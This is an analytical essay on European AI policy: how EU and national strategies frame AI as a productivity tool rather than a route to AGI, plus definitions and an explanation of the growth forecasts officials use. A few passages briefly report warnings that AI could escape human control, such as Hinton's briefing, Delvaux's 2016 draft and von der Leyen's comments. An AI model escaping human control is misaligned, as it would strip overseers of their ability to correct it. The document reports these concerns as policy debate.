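# Why official European AI strategies treat AI as a normal technology

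## What "normal" and "transformative" mean, and who writes European AI policy

The European Union (EU) and nearly all of its 27 member states have published strategies for artificial intelligence (AI), setting out how they plan to fund research, build data centres, train workers and bring AI into companies and public services. Most of these strategies treat AI as a tool for raising productivity, which European firms and public offices should adopt faster. They contain little about machines that could match people at most mental work, or about an economy growing many times faster than today's. But the AI Act, the EU's main law on the subject, has special rules for the most capable models, and Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, has spoken publicly about AI approaching human reasoning.

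A recent case shows why the pattern needs explaining. On 30 November 2026 Jim Hagemann Snabe, the EU's special envoy for industrial AI, handed von der Leyen a blueprint for AI in European industry. B.T.'s *Europa har 12 til 18 måneder til at komme med i AI-kapløbet* (2026), a Danish wire report, says he had planned to deliver an ordinary report in March 2027, but AI was moving too fast to wait. Yet the blueprint was chiefly a plan for putting AI to work in health, transport, farming and food, defence and space, advanced manufacturing, and robotics. Von der Leyen welcomed it in the same spirit, saying she wants European innovation to "reach our hospitals, factories and farms in months", according to EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026).

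The blueprint covers more than adoption. Snabe also wants Europe to raise its share of the world's AI computing capacity from under 5% to 15% by 2030 and to develop its own models. Gaveas (2026), in *Στη φον ντερ Λάιεν η έκθεση για τον μετασχηματισμό οικονομίας και κοινωνίας*, also reported proposals to reshape taxation and the welfare state, which suggests that the blueprint treats AI as more than a minor productivity tool. Still, the speed of AI had a more visible effect on the document's date than on its subject.

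In December 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from three American companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. These models work as agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and they often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI has also proved famous mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. Developers' methods for controlling and monitoring such systems remain imperfect.

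### The vocabulary of advanced AI

Much of the disagreement about European strategy comes from people using the same few words for different things. *Frontier AI* is the easiest of these terms to define. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), a plan that independent experts wrote between May and September of that year, defines it as the most capable general-purpose AI systems available at a given time. The term is relative, so today's frontier model will be an ordinary one in a year or two.

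*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is harder to define. In *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) define it as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work. This definition allows for some tasks at which people remain better, and it doesn't require a system to be conscious or able to do physical work. They acknowledge that researchers contest the term and that some refuse to use it. They wrote for RAND Europe, a policy research institute, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank.

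Some people use a stricter definition, under which AGI is a single system able to perform *all* economically valuable tasks. This standard is much harder to meet, and it may also change, because automation makes some tasks cheap and pushes people towards others, which then become the valuable ones. Two people may therefore agree about what AI will be able to do but disagree about whether AGI will arrive in 2032 or never, only because they define it differently.

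*Superintelligence* means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, whereas AGI would roughly match human ability. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea of superintelligence its standard form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

*Transformative AI* is defined by its effect on the world rather than by what the machine can do. The usual definition comes from Holden Karnofsky of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, who in 2016 described it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Some economists prefer this term to AGI because it avoids comparing machines with minds. An AI system that excelled at laboratory science but could do little else might transform the economy without being AGI. AGI might also change relatively little if regulators kept it out of most workplaces.

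*Explosive growth* is narrower still, since it concerns only the size of the economy. Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, used a threshold of 30% a year for world output in his report *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021). The euro area has grown about 1% a year over the past two decades, as B.T. noted. An economy takes about 70 years to double at 1%, and a little over two and a half years at 30%. An economy could change as deeply as it did in the Industrial Revolution at growth rates far below Davidson's threshold, so a forecaster can expect transformative AI but not explosive growth.

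Official European documents use these terms more loosely. The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* refers to a "transformational shift" in the same passage that describes AI as having just begun to enter key sectors of the economy. EUbusiness described Snabe's six sectors as places where AI could bring "transformative benefits". Neither phrase implies a second Industrial Revolution, so a reader who counts uses of "transformative" in EU documents will overestimate how much transformation their authors expect.

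### What "normal" means

The phrase "AI as normal technology" comes from an essay of that name by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. They intend it as a description of AI today, a prediction about the foreseeable future, and a prescription to treat AI as a tool that people can and should keep under their control. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean "unimportant". They expect AI to have large effects on the economy and society, but over decades, because people and organisations have to rebuild their work around a new technology before they see the benefits. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent, and they consider the usual conception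 of superintelligence incoherent.

Readers have still misunderstood the word "normal". In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up to the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that it does not mean mundane or predictable. They point out that few people foresaw the social effects of cars and social media, and they expect the same of chatbots. They would have preferred the title "AI as Technology" if they had thought it would make the contrast clear. They also deny being sceptics, and say their expectations about AI and jobs are towards the aggressive end of what labour economists predict.

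The European Commission's first AI strategy, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (2018), likened AI to the steam engine and electricity seven years before Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay. European officials had thus reached a similar view without it, so "normal-technology framing" is an outside label for their documents. The label fits imperfectly, because a ministry can describe AI as a productivity tool without holding any theory of how technology and society interact.

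### Three separate claims

Someone who calls AI a normal technology may be making a claim about how capable AI will become, how fast it will spread, or how much of the future a government should plan for. People usually make these claims together in debate, but the claims rest on different evidence, and a person can accept one while rejecting the others.

To assess how capable AI could become, Negele and colleagues review expert surveys and forecasting models, and ask whether a shortage of data, better algorithms or compute (the specialised chips and data centres that AI needs) would block further progress. They conclude, with substantial uncertainty, that AGI could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. Narayanan and Kapoor are closer to this view than their title suggests. They describe a world with AI far more advanced than today's, and they accept that AI methods could improve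 suddenly. They disagree with believers in superintelligence about whether such systems could escape human control or far exceed human ability at most real tasks.

How fast AI spreads depends on people and organisations. Narayanan and Kapoor use *adoption* to mean one person or firm deciding to use a technology, and *diffusion* to mean the wider social process, which may require new company structures, habits and laws. A hospital can buy a diagnostic system in a week but need years to change its staffing, liability rules and training. Hours of use, reorganised workplaces and productivity figures are direct evidence of how fast AI is spreading, while AI models' exam scores are only indirect evidence.

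Both sides tend to overlook that this distinction makes news about AI capabilities a poor test of the normal-technology view. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025, interest in the normal-technology essay surged. Its authors found this strange because, as they wrote in the guide, they expect effects to be gradual "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". By the same reasoning, a breakthrough should not count against their view. This reasoning is consistent, but it makes the view slow to test, since the evidence that could overturn it arrives years after the capabilities do.

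Capability and diffusion are also probably not fully independent. If AI agents became good enough to do the reorganising themselves (rewriting a firm's software, retraining its staff, drafting its compliance documents), more capable AI would also spread faster. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the main obstacles lie outside the AI system, in institutions, laws and the consequences of errors, so better technical design cannot remove them. This is probably the most important disagreement between the two camps. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples is an air traffic control system that has kept mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks, which supports their view. Their opponents' argument is much stronger for a small company with no old systems to replace.

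Which outcomes to plan for is a policy decision that no forecast can settle. Narayanan and Kapoor say they describe the median outcome and have not tried to assign probabilities to the alternatives. A finance ministry that put the chance of very fast change before 2035 at one in ten would be right to assume slow change in its central forecast. It might still want a plan for fast change, much as it prepares for a banking crisis it does not expect. The value of such a plan depends on how much damage an unprepared country would suffer and how much the preparations cost.

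*AI Preparedness*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, sets out five paths that AI could take, from a plateau in which progress slows to a takeoff in which AI systems automate their own improvement. It warns that betting heavily on one path leaves governments unready for the others. Negele and colleagues, several of whom work at the same think tank, want the Commission President to order an "AGI Preparedness Report", ideally finished within six months and presented to Europe's national leaders. The case for preparing depends on AGI being plausible and its effects being large, but does not require AGI to be likely.

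Narayanan and Kapoor object that preparation can do harm. They argue that drastic measures that assume superintelligent AI is hard to control would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be normal, because its dangers would then resemble those of earlier technologies, such as inequality. They would rather see governments reduce their uncertainty and build resilience, the ability to absorb shocks nobody predicted. That narrows the dispute considerably. Better monitoring of frontier models or a crisis plan for a large AI-enabled cyberattack would make sense to both camps, but only one would favor emergency limits on who may develop AI.

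A strategy that covers only adoption may rest on any of these claims, or on none. Officials may doubt that AI will become much more capable, expect it to spread slowly, or leave unlikely futures to another department. Unofficial strategists are largely answering different questions. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* leaves out how best to support adoption and diffusion, and concentrates on access to frontier AI, economic strength and protection against shocks. It opens by warning that the prosperity, sovereignty and security of all Europeans are at risk without far-reaching action beginning in 2026.

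### Who decides what in the EU

The European Commission is the EU's executive. It has one member from each member state, including its president, and is almost the only body that can propose EU laws. It also writes most of the EU's strategies. The European Council brings together the national leaders, who set the Union's general direction and priorities but do not pass laws. The Council of the EU is a separate body made up of ministers from the national governments. It passes laws together with the European Parliament, whose members voters elect directly. For most laws, Parliament and the Council of the EU must agree on the same text.

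Member states control most public spending and national security, both of which matter a great deal for AI. The EU's budget is roughly 1% of the Union's yearly income, while national governments spend close to half of that income. The EU treaties leave national security as the sole responsibility of each state. The Commission can therefore propose a European data centre programme, but it cannot order a national treasury to pay for one or direct an intelligence service to study foreign AI models. Governments also write their own AI strategies, usually through the ministries for the economy, research or digital affairs.

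Outside advisers also contribute. Snabe is an unpaid special adviser until 31 March 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence*. He can make recommendations, which the Commission has promised to review. Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026) lists simpler rules, faster certification and more investment among his requests, each of which someone else would have to decide on.

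A strategy differs from a law in who must approve it and whom it binds. The Commission usually issues a strategy as a "Communication", which it adopts on its own authority and addresses to the other institutions. The *AI Continent Action Plan* is a Communication that announces intentions, spending programmes and future proposals, and no court will penalise a company for ignoring it. Snabe's blueprint is advice to the Commission, and *EU unveils 'industrial AI blueprint' to lead global race* (The News International, 2026) accurately calls it a non-binding roadmap.

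The AI Act, by contrast, is a regulation, which applies directly in every EU member state. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, Parliament and the Council of the EU negotiated over the text, and it entered into force in August 2024. Its duties take effect in stages, and authorities can fine companies that break it. A law like this has to be more precise than a strategy. Lawmakers who want to regulate the most capable models have to write down which models those are, while officials can leave human-level AI out of a Communication, or mention it in half a sentence, without legal consequences.

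## What EU and national AI strategies say and leave out

In half a sentence of its *AI Continent Action Plan* of April 2025, the European Commission predicted that the next generation of frontier models would bring a leap in capability "towards Artificial General Intelligence", meaning AI that could take on very complex and varied tasks and match human abilities. The Commission gave no year, probability or source. Taken literally, the prediction was bold, because developers were releasing a new generation of models every year or two, so the leap would probably have come before anyone could finish the data centres that the plan proposed.

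The official Danish version of the plan, the European Commission's *Handlingsplan for AI-kontinentet* (2025), moves almost directly from AGI to Europe's "AI factories", publicly funded centres where researchers and start-ups can train models. The best equipped of these had up to 25,000 advanced processors. Officials reasoned that leading the next wave of AI would take far more, so they proposed up to five "gigafactories" with over 100,000 processors each to train models with hundreds of trillions of parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns from data. A new investment facility would raise €20 billion, partly from private investors.

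The plan covers five areas: computing, data, adoption in important sectors, skills, and easier compliance with the AI Act. None covers what governments should do if the leap comes. The Commission did reserve some computing time for emergencies, but there it describes AI as a tool for managing a crisis, not as a possible cause of one.

The plan's sentence about AGI may still have been sincere, since a government that expected AGI would want more computing power, perhaps before anything else. But it would also want to know how human-level AI would affect wages, tax revenue and security, and the plan includes no work on those questions. So AGI served mainly as an argument for building data centres.

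The plan contained little about work, even for readers who expect nothing unusual from AI. industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial trade unions, welcomed the computing plans but complained that the Commission had no initiative on AI in the workplace. A year later, PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Continent Action Plan delivers major milestones* reported progress under the same headings: a strategy for sharing data, simpler rules, a legal office to help technology workers move from India, and work on an AI skills academy.

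### Similar sectors since 2021

The Commission's first AI strategy, in 2018, defined AI as systems that analyse their surroundings and act with some autonomy to reach specific goals. This definition sets no upper limit on what AI can do. But the strategy's targets were for public and private investment of €20 billion by the end of 2020 and more than €20 billion a year over the following decade.

In the *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the Commission promised €1 billion a year from the EU's research and digital programmes and kept the wider target of €20 billion. It also chose seven fields where Europe should use AI: climate and the environment, health, robotics, the public sector, policing and migration, transport, and farming.

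Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, was more anxious in *The Future of European Competitiveness* (2024), a report that von der Leyen had requested. He argued that Europe had largely missed the productivity gains of the internet and that AI offered a chance to make up for this. He also warned that Europe was weak in the technology itself, because American developers had built about 70% of the world's foundation models (large models that others adapt to many uses) since 2017. His main industrial proposal for AI was a set of priorities for ten sectors, from carmaking to healthcare.

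Health, transport, farming and robotics appear in the 2021 plan, in Draghi's report, in the Apply AI Strategy of 2025 and in the blueprint of 2026. In April 2021 the best-known language model was GPT-3, which could write passable paragraphs, and by November 2026 AI agents were doing a day's skilled programming unaided. The list barely changed over that time, which suggests that officials start with the parts of the economy where Europe is strong or short of workers and ask what AI could do for each. This method produces sensible projects, but it doesn't obviously account for a system that can do most kinds of mental work at once.

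### The Apply AI Strategy, counted

In October 2025, the European Commission announced a strategy devoted to AI adoption, the *Apply AI Strategy* (2025), and a separate strategy for AI in science (European Commission, *Commission launches two strategies to speed up AI uptake in European industry*, 2025). The annexes to the *Apply AI Strategy* list every action with a target date, which makes the actions unusually easy to check.

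The strategies contain about 70 actions, and the latest target date is the end of 2027. The terms "artificial general intelligence", "AGI" and "superintelligence" do not appear. "Adoption" and "uptake" together appear ten times, and "frontier" appears five times.

The five uses of "frontier" show why word counts need care. Two refer to specialised models, one for manufacturing and one for weather and the environment. The other three concern one action, the Frontier AI Initiative, which the Commission planned to launch in early 2026. It would bring together leading companies and universities and hold EU-wide competitions to develop open frontier models. This is a serious attempt to build advanced AI in Europe, yet the Commission listed it under the heading "Supporting AI as a production factor". In economics, a production factor is an input such as labour, land or machinery.

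Other actions are much more specific. The Commission wants a network of AI-powered medical screening centres by mid-2027, a competition to discover new drugs, cities that test self-driving services, and a shared toolbox of AI software for public offices. It would also offer retraining to workers at risk of losing their jobs, including to AI, but retraining helps only if there are other jobs that people still do better or more cheaply than machines.

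The Commission prepared its strategy through meetings with each sector. Total attendance was roughly 3,100, with some people counted more than once, and the largest meeting, on the public sector, drew about 800. None of the listed meetings was about frontier AI. That may partly explain why the strategy treats AI as a normal technology, since a farmer or hospital manager invited to discuss AI in farming or medicine has little reason to bring up AGI.

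The technological sovereignty package of 2026 came closer to the question of who controls advanced AI. According to The Next Web's *Von der Leyen’s AI envoy pick triggers conflict-of-interest backlash*, it includes a Cloud and AI Development Act, a second Chips Act and new restrictions on American cloud companies that handle sensitive government data. These measures are motivated by concern about dependence on foreign suppliers. That concern makes sense whether AI turns out to be like electricity or unlike any earlier technology, so the package is little evidence of which the Commission expects.

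### What the industrial AI blueprint proposes

Snabe's blueprint of 30 November 2026 contains ten initiatives, one for each of his six sectors and one for each of four layers of underlying technology. The News International lists all ten. He wants preventive and personalised care in health, autonomous vehicles in transport, a more connected food supply in farming, and a new generation of systems in defence and space. The initiatives for manufacturing and robotics are mostly about competitiveness. For the four technology layers, he wants globally competitive AI models, more computing power, next-generation semiconductors, and forms of governance that let people choose, audit and overrule AI systems.

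Vyggo (2026) explains in *Europe must accelerate to catch up in AI* that every initiative pairs a goal for 2030 with steps for the next twelve months. The best-known goal is a 15% share of world computing capacity. B.T. also reports plans for a European microchip design house, and for European language and industrial models to use in research and cybersecurity.

Snabe delivered the blueprint early because AI was advancing so quickly, and in it he gave Europe about 12 to 18 months to gain momentum. That window is for becoming a leader in the responsible development and use of industrial AI, so the deadline comes from competitors rather than a short AGI timeline. According to the blueprint's figures, as reported in 凤凰网's *欧盟工业AI蓝图* (2026), a Chinese news report, the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, China 35, and Europe, including Britain, two.

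It is less clear what Europe should do about frontier models. The Chinese report describes Snabe's answer as changing lanes, from general-purpose models to industrial AI, where Europe has engineering knowledge and good factory data. It adds that Europe would face competition there too, since China installed about 59% of the world's new industrial robots in 2025. Yet one of the ten initiatives is about competitive AI models, so Snabe has not given up on them entirely. At the presentation, von der Leyen conceded that Europe was "perhaps" behind in building the most advanced models, but said it was very well placed to use them. B.T. reported that her examples were robots that weed French fields and AI that helps German doctors tailor kidney cancer treatment to the patient.

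Von der Leyen had gone further in September, when she told the European Parliament that Europe need not develop the leading technology itself to get the most value from it. B.T.'s *Von der Leyen vil bruge industridata til at få Europa frem* (2026) reported two Danish reactions. Thomas Bolander, who studies logic and AI at the Technical University of Denmark, thought it was dangerous for Europe not to control the whole chain. He also expected algorithmic breakthroughs that would make strong models cheaper to run. Mikkel Flyverbom of Copenhagen Business School was relieved, because he thought a race would be ruinously expensive and Europe would lose it anyway. He thought American companies had done Europe a favour by paying for the early work.

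Flyverbom's argument is strong as long as American companies keep selling their best models to Europeans at an affordable price. If AI is an ordinary technology, they probably will, just as they sell software today. But that assumption looks less safe the more decisive AI becomes for military or economic power. The disagreement about European models is therefore partly about how transformative AI will be.

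The blueprint departs furthest from the usual pattern in the proposals on tax and the welfare state that Gaveas reported. Making farms and hospitals more productive doesn't normally require a new tax system. Such proposals make most sense if AI shifts income from wages to profits or changes how many people work, although Europe's ageing population would be a reason for reform even without AI.

The 15% target is not a departure of that kind, because the number of chips a government wants doesn't show what it expects from AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one*, reported that in September the unofficial *Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* had set the same target for the same year. Its contributors wanted the capacity because they took transformative AI seriously, while Snabe wants it mainly for industry.

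The public can comment on the blueprint until 22 January 2027, and the Commission plans to assess progress in March.

### The leaders' meeting in Dublin

Two weeks before the blueprint, on 13 November 2026, the EU's national leaders met informally in Dublin and discussed AI in depth for the first time. The figures from the meeting were about investment. Von der Leyen expected to mobilise around €30 billion for seven gigafactories, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). The Action Plan had two fewer, at a similar cost of about €4 billion each. The News International put the public share at up to €10 billion, leaving at least two-thirds to private investors.

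Von der Leyen also said Europe needed at least €500 billion, but reports differ on what the money was for. Xinhua linked the sum to Europe's wider goal of technological sovereignty, while B.T.'s *Von der Leyen* (2026) described it as investment in computing power. If all of it went to computing power, it would be more than sixteen times the gigafactory plan and would suggest that the Commission expects enormous demand for AI. It would be a more familiar kind of industrial policy if it were spread over chips, cloud services, software and other technologies. Xinhua's version fits better with the Commission's other announcements.

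The leaders also heard about the dangers of AI. *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they were briefed by Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who warns that AI could escape human control. On her way in, von der Leyen told reporters that the leaders had to discuss AI's opportunities and the risk that it could get out of control, a risk that no official strategy document states so bluntly.

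EconoTimes' *EU Leaders Debate Funding to Build Europe’s AI Capacity in Dublin* (2026) reported that a note guiding the discussion listed Europe's reliance on foreign suppliers for computing, cloud services, chips, software and advanced models. António Costa, the President of the European Council, called for faster adoption and more investment. He also stressed supervision and international cooperation, and wanted AI's effects on society to be a central theme of the 2027 Social Summit. The Dublin meeting produced a budget for data centres but left the risks for a later meeting, with Costa promising that the EU would return to the subject in February 2027.

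### National strategies

The national documents resemble the EU's, but a few state their assumptions more openly, most clearly Germany's first AI strategy, from 2018. The government distinguished "strong" AI, which would equal or exceed human intellect, from "weak" AI, which solves particular problems, and based its policy on weak AI. This was reasonable in 2018, when even the best systems each did only one thing. But the choice also set the scope of German AI policy, and it included an implicit forecast that few readers would look for in a paragraph of definitions.

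Later German documents built on that choice. A 2020 update raised planned federal spending from €3 billion to €5 billion, and the government's High-Tech Agenda of July 2025 set a target of producing 10% of German economic output with AI by 2030. There is no settled way to measure that share. If it includes the work of an accountant who uses a chatbot, Germany may meet the target early without any noticeable change.

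France has more ambition to build advanced AI, helped by Mistral and by €109 billion of investment pledges that President Emmanuel Macron announced in February 2025. But its expectations were moderate. In *IA: notre ambition pour la France* (2024), a government commission led by the economist Philippe Aghion and the technology executive Anne Bouverot anticipated neither mass unemployment nor an automatic acceleration of growth. The government's 2025 plan, "Osez l'IA" ("Dare to use AI"), then aimed for all large companies, 80% of small and medium-sized ones and half of the very smallest to adopt AI by 2030.

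Aghion is also listed as a contributor to *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe*, from September 2026. It includes a warning that contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it, so this doesn't prove that he changed his mind. But he was one of the main advisers behind France's moderate expectations, and two years later he evidently thought Europe needed a plan for larger effects from AI.

Italy's strategy for 2024 to 2026 covers research, public administration, companies and training, with particular emphasis on the small firms that dominate the Italian economy. Spain's strategy of May 2024 came with €1.5 billion, and its most distinctive project is ALIA, a family of public language models in Spanish and the country's other official languages. Both governments want to keep their firms and languages from missing out on AI.

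In its AI policy of December 2020, the Polish government cited estimates that AI could add up to 2.65 percentage points to yearly growth and automate about 49% of working time in Poland by 2030. Automating half of all working hours within a decade would be a very large change. Yet the policy consists of the usual measures for education, science, companies and public services, and the government expected better-paid jobs to follow.

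Estonia's government calls an AI application a *kratt*, after a creature in Estonian folklore that its master builds from household odds and ends and brings to life to do chores. In the stories, the kratt turns on its master if he leaves it without work. The government's 2019 plans for AI were more modest. It set aside at least €10 million over three years and aimed to have 50 uses of AI in the public sector by the end of 2020.

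### The Dutch account of AI as a "system technology"

The Dutch gave the fullest explanation of why AI should be seen this way. The Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy, an independent body that advises the government on long-term questions, published *Opgave AI. De nieuwe systeemtechnologie* (in English, *Mission AI*) in November 2021. More than three years before Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, the council called AI a system technology, comparable to electricity and the combustion engine, and drew lessons from how societies had absorbed those technologies.

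A system technology, in the council's sense, spreads through the whole economy, keeps improving, and leads people to invent other things around it. Its effects are hard to foresee. The council concluded that governments have five long-running tasks: clearing up false ideas about AI, making it work in particular settings, involving the people it affects, regulating it, and deciding on the country's position in the world.

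This is a demanding view of government, and it shows that treating AI as a normal technology need not lead to complacency. The weak point is the treatment of AI that surpasses humans, which the council discussed mainly under "demystification", among the images that distract people from practical questions. That was defensible a year before ChatGPT, but when a possibility is treated as a myth, nobody has the job of checking whether it has become more likely. The Dutch government's vision on generative AI, from January 2024, took account of newer technology in other respects but still concentrated on safe and fair use.

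### How the documents compare

The table compares the documents on the same five questions. "No measure" means that none of a document's main targets or actions is about AGI, superintelligence or a sudden jump in capability.

| Document | What AI is | Effect expected | By when | Main target | AGI, superintelligence or a sudden jump |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU strategy, 2018 | Systems that pursue goals with some autonomy | Like the steam engine or electricity | No date | €20 billion of investment a year | No measure |
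| Coordinated Plan, 2021 | A technology for seven fields | Economic and social benefits | No date | €1 billion a year from EU programmes | No measure |
| Draghi report, 2024 | A new digital revolution | A chance to close the productivity gap | No date | AI priorities for ten sectors | No measure |
| AI Continent Action Plan, 2025 | A shift that has only just begun | Full effect still unclear | No date | Up to five gigafactories | Leap "towards" AGI with the next generation of models |
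| Apply AI Strategy, annexes, 2025 | A factor of production | Faster adoption in each sector | Actions due by end of 2027 | About 70 actions | No mentions of AGI or superintelligence |
| Sovereignty package, 2026 | Infrastructure Europe should control | Less dependence on foreign suppliers | No date | New laws on cloud, AI and chips | No measure |
| Industrial AI blueprint, 2026 | A tool entering the physical world | Higher growth and competitiveness | 2030 | 15% of world computing capacity | No measure |
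| Germany, 2018 and 2025 | "Weak" AI for particular problems | Growth and competitiveness | 2030 | 10% of output with AI | Sets "strong" AI aside |
| France, 2024 and 2025 | A technology to master and adopt | No mass unemployment, no automatic growth | 2030 | 80% of small and medium-sized firms using AI | No measure |
| Italy, 2024 | A tool for firms and administration | Help for small firms and services | 2026 | Measures in four areas | No measure |
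| Spain, 2024 | A technology to spread through the economy | Productivity and better services | No date | €1.5 billion, public language models | No measure |
| Dutch scientific council, 2021 | A system technology | Deep and hard to foresee | Decades | Five tasks for government | Part of "demystification" |
| Poland, 2020 | A driver of growth | Up to 49% of working time automated | 2030 | Measures in six areas | No measure |
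| Estonia, 2019 | A digital helper, or *kratt* | Better public services | 2020 | 50 public-sector uses | No measure |

Most of the dates in the strategies are targets for when governments want firms to be using AI, rather than predictions about AI itself. Only Poland's estimate of working time gives a year for a large effect. This makes the strategies hard to prove wrong. If AI transformed the economy in 2029, that would not contradict a forecast by Spain or Italy, because neither published one.

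### Earlier texts that took the possibility seriously

European institutions discussed machines that surpass people before the recent strategies were written. In a May 2016 draft report on the law of robotics, Mady Delvaux, a member of the European Parliament from Luxembourg, wrote that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity within a few decades. She added that if people did not prepare, this might threaten their control over AI and even the survival of the species.

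Parliament adopted a milder text in February 2017. It kept the possibility that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity, but changed the timeframe from "a few decades" to "the long-term" and dropped the mention of the survival of the species. Public debate focused mostly on the resolution's idea of giving robots a legal status as "electronic persons", which many AI researchers and lawyers attacked. The passage on superhuman AI attracted little attention and led to no policy.

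The European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, workers and other groups, also discussed superintelligence in a May 2017 opinion. Its rapporteur, Catelijne Muller, reported warnings from Stephen Hawking and others, and responded with the principle of "human in command", under which people decide whether and how to use AI. The French parliamentary office for science and technology had just published a report with the aim to "demystify" AI in its title, four years before the Dutch council adopted the same aim.

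The Commission's high-level expert group on AI compromised on long-term concerns in its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019). It advised keeping them in view as possible "black swans", rare events with very large effects, but put AGI and superintelligence in a footnote and added that many people considered them unrealistic.

By May 2022, less than seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Parliament had become openly sceptical about general AI. In a resolution on AI in the digital age, it described general AI, superintelligence and the "singularity" (a point at which AI progress runs away from human control) as hypothetical concepts behind many public fears. It noted doubts about whether such AI was possible and told legislators to concentrate on present risks.

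European politicians thus grew more doubtful about human-level AI while progress towards it accelerated. Delvaux's draft had little technical evidence behind it, so her colleagues had some reason to soften it. Politicians had no such reason to leave the subject alone after 2022. Apart from the sentence in the Action Plan, the main exceptions since then are the AI Act's rules for the most capable models and von der Leyen's speeches.

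### Rare subjects and missing ones

The frankest passages tend to come from non-binding documents and remarks. Delvaux's warning was in a draft, the tax and welfare proposals are in an adviser's blueprint, the worry about foreign models was in a note for an informal meeting, and von der Leyen's remark about uncontrolled AI was a comment to reporters. The Action Plan is the exception, since the whole Commission adopted it. Officials and politicians are evidently able to discuss these subjects, but they seldom do so in documents that carry a budget.

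The targets and measures of the strategies in the table also include no probability that AGI will arrive by a given year and no estimate of what explosive growth would do to public finances. Nor do they include a second scenario in which AI progresses much faster than expected, with a list of what the government would then do differently. This is odd, because European authorities plan for unlikely events in other areas. Every two years the European Banking Authority tests how the largest banks would cope with a severe recession that it does not predict.

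The strategies also don't specify any result in AI research or change in the labour market that would oblige a government to revise its strategy. The AI Observatory, which the Commission intended to set up by mid-2026 under the Apply AI Strategy, could plausibly monitor for such events. Its task is to develop indicators of AI's impact in each sector and to follow trends. Sector indicators are good at showing whether hospitals and factories are adopting AI, but they would probably register a jump in what AI can do only after it had begun to change those workplaces, when a government would have less time to respond.

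## How official forecasts arrive at modest growth

Few of the AI strategies contain a growth forecast, but the economists who advise European governments do produce them, and they predict modest growth. In November 2026 the Commission expected the EU economy to grow by 1.4% that year, 1.4% in 2027 and 1.5% in 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU economy shows resilience, but inflation, risks cloud outlook* (2026). The forecast took AI into account. Foreign demand for parts used in the AI build-out had helped European exports, and the Commission thought faster adoption could raise productivity but also disrupt labour markets, yet it still expected growth to stay close to its usual rate.

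A forecast that ends in 2028 would miss AI's slower effects. Most European officials forecast the next five or ten years using versions of a formula that the economist Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology set out in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). Their estimates differ mainly because they put different numbers into the formula.

### The standard calculation

The formula has two parts:

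productivity gain = share of the economy's tasks that AI takes on × average cost saving on those tasks

Productivity here means total factor productivity (TFP), the output that an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. The reasoning comes from Hulten's theorem. If a country spends 5% of its income on accounting, and accounting becomes 20% cheaper, the country can buy everything it bought before and have 1% of its income left over. Savings on other tasks add up in the same way, as long as they are small.

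Acemoglu gets his two numbers from four estimates for the United States:

- AI could help with tasks that make up 19.9% of the economy.
- Using it would be profitable for 23% of those tasks. Multiplying the two gives about 4.6% of the economy.
- Where firms use AI, it cuts labour costs by 27%.
- Labour accounts for about 53.5% of the cost of these tasks, so the total saving is about 14.4%.

The result is 0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66% over ten years. That is less than 0.07 percentage points a year, so an economy growing at 1.40% would instead grow at about 1.47%. An earlier draft used a slightly higher labour share and got about 0.7%, which some European studies still quote. Acemoglu thought even 0.66% might be too high, because the experiments behind it tested AI on tasks that are easy to learn. Allowing for harder tasks, he got about 0.53%.

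The arithmetic is fine, but some of the inputs are weak. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision (software that interprets images), not language models, and reflects costs at the time of the study. *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) objects that Acemoglu in effect assumes no further fall in the cost of AI for a decade. If costs fell by 22% a year, roughly the recent trend for computing, the profitable share would rise to about 50% in ten years. If they fell by 50% a year, it would reach about 80%.

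The 27% is the average result of two experiments, one on customer service (14%) and one on professional writing (40%). Acemoglu left out a third, in which programmers became 55.8% more productive, because he considered the task too narrow. That was defensible in 2024 but looks worse now that AI agents do so much programming.

### The estimates that European officials use

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has the most detailed European version. In *Artificial Intelligence and Productivity in Europe*, Misch, Park and colleagues (2025) applied Acemoglu's formula to 31 countries and ran 44 scenarios. Using Acemoglu's own inputs, they estimated a productivity gain of nearly 0.8% for Europe. Their preferred scenario gave 1.1%. It assumed that AI could do more tasks, but firms would find it profitable for only 18% of them on average, because Europe's lower wages reduce the savings from replacing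 labour. The gain was about 2% in Luxembourg, which has a large financial sector, and less than a quarter of that in Romania. One scenario for Norway reached 5.1%.

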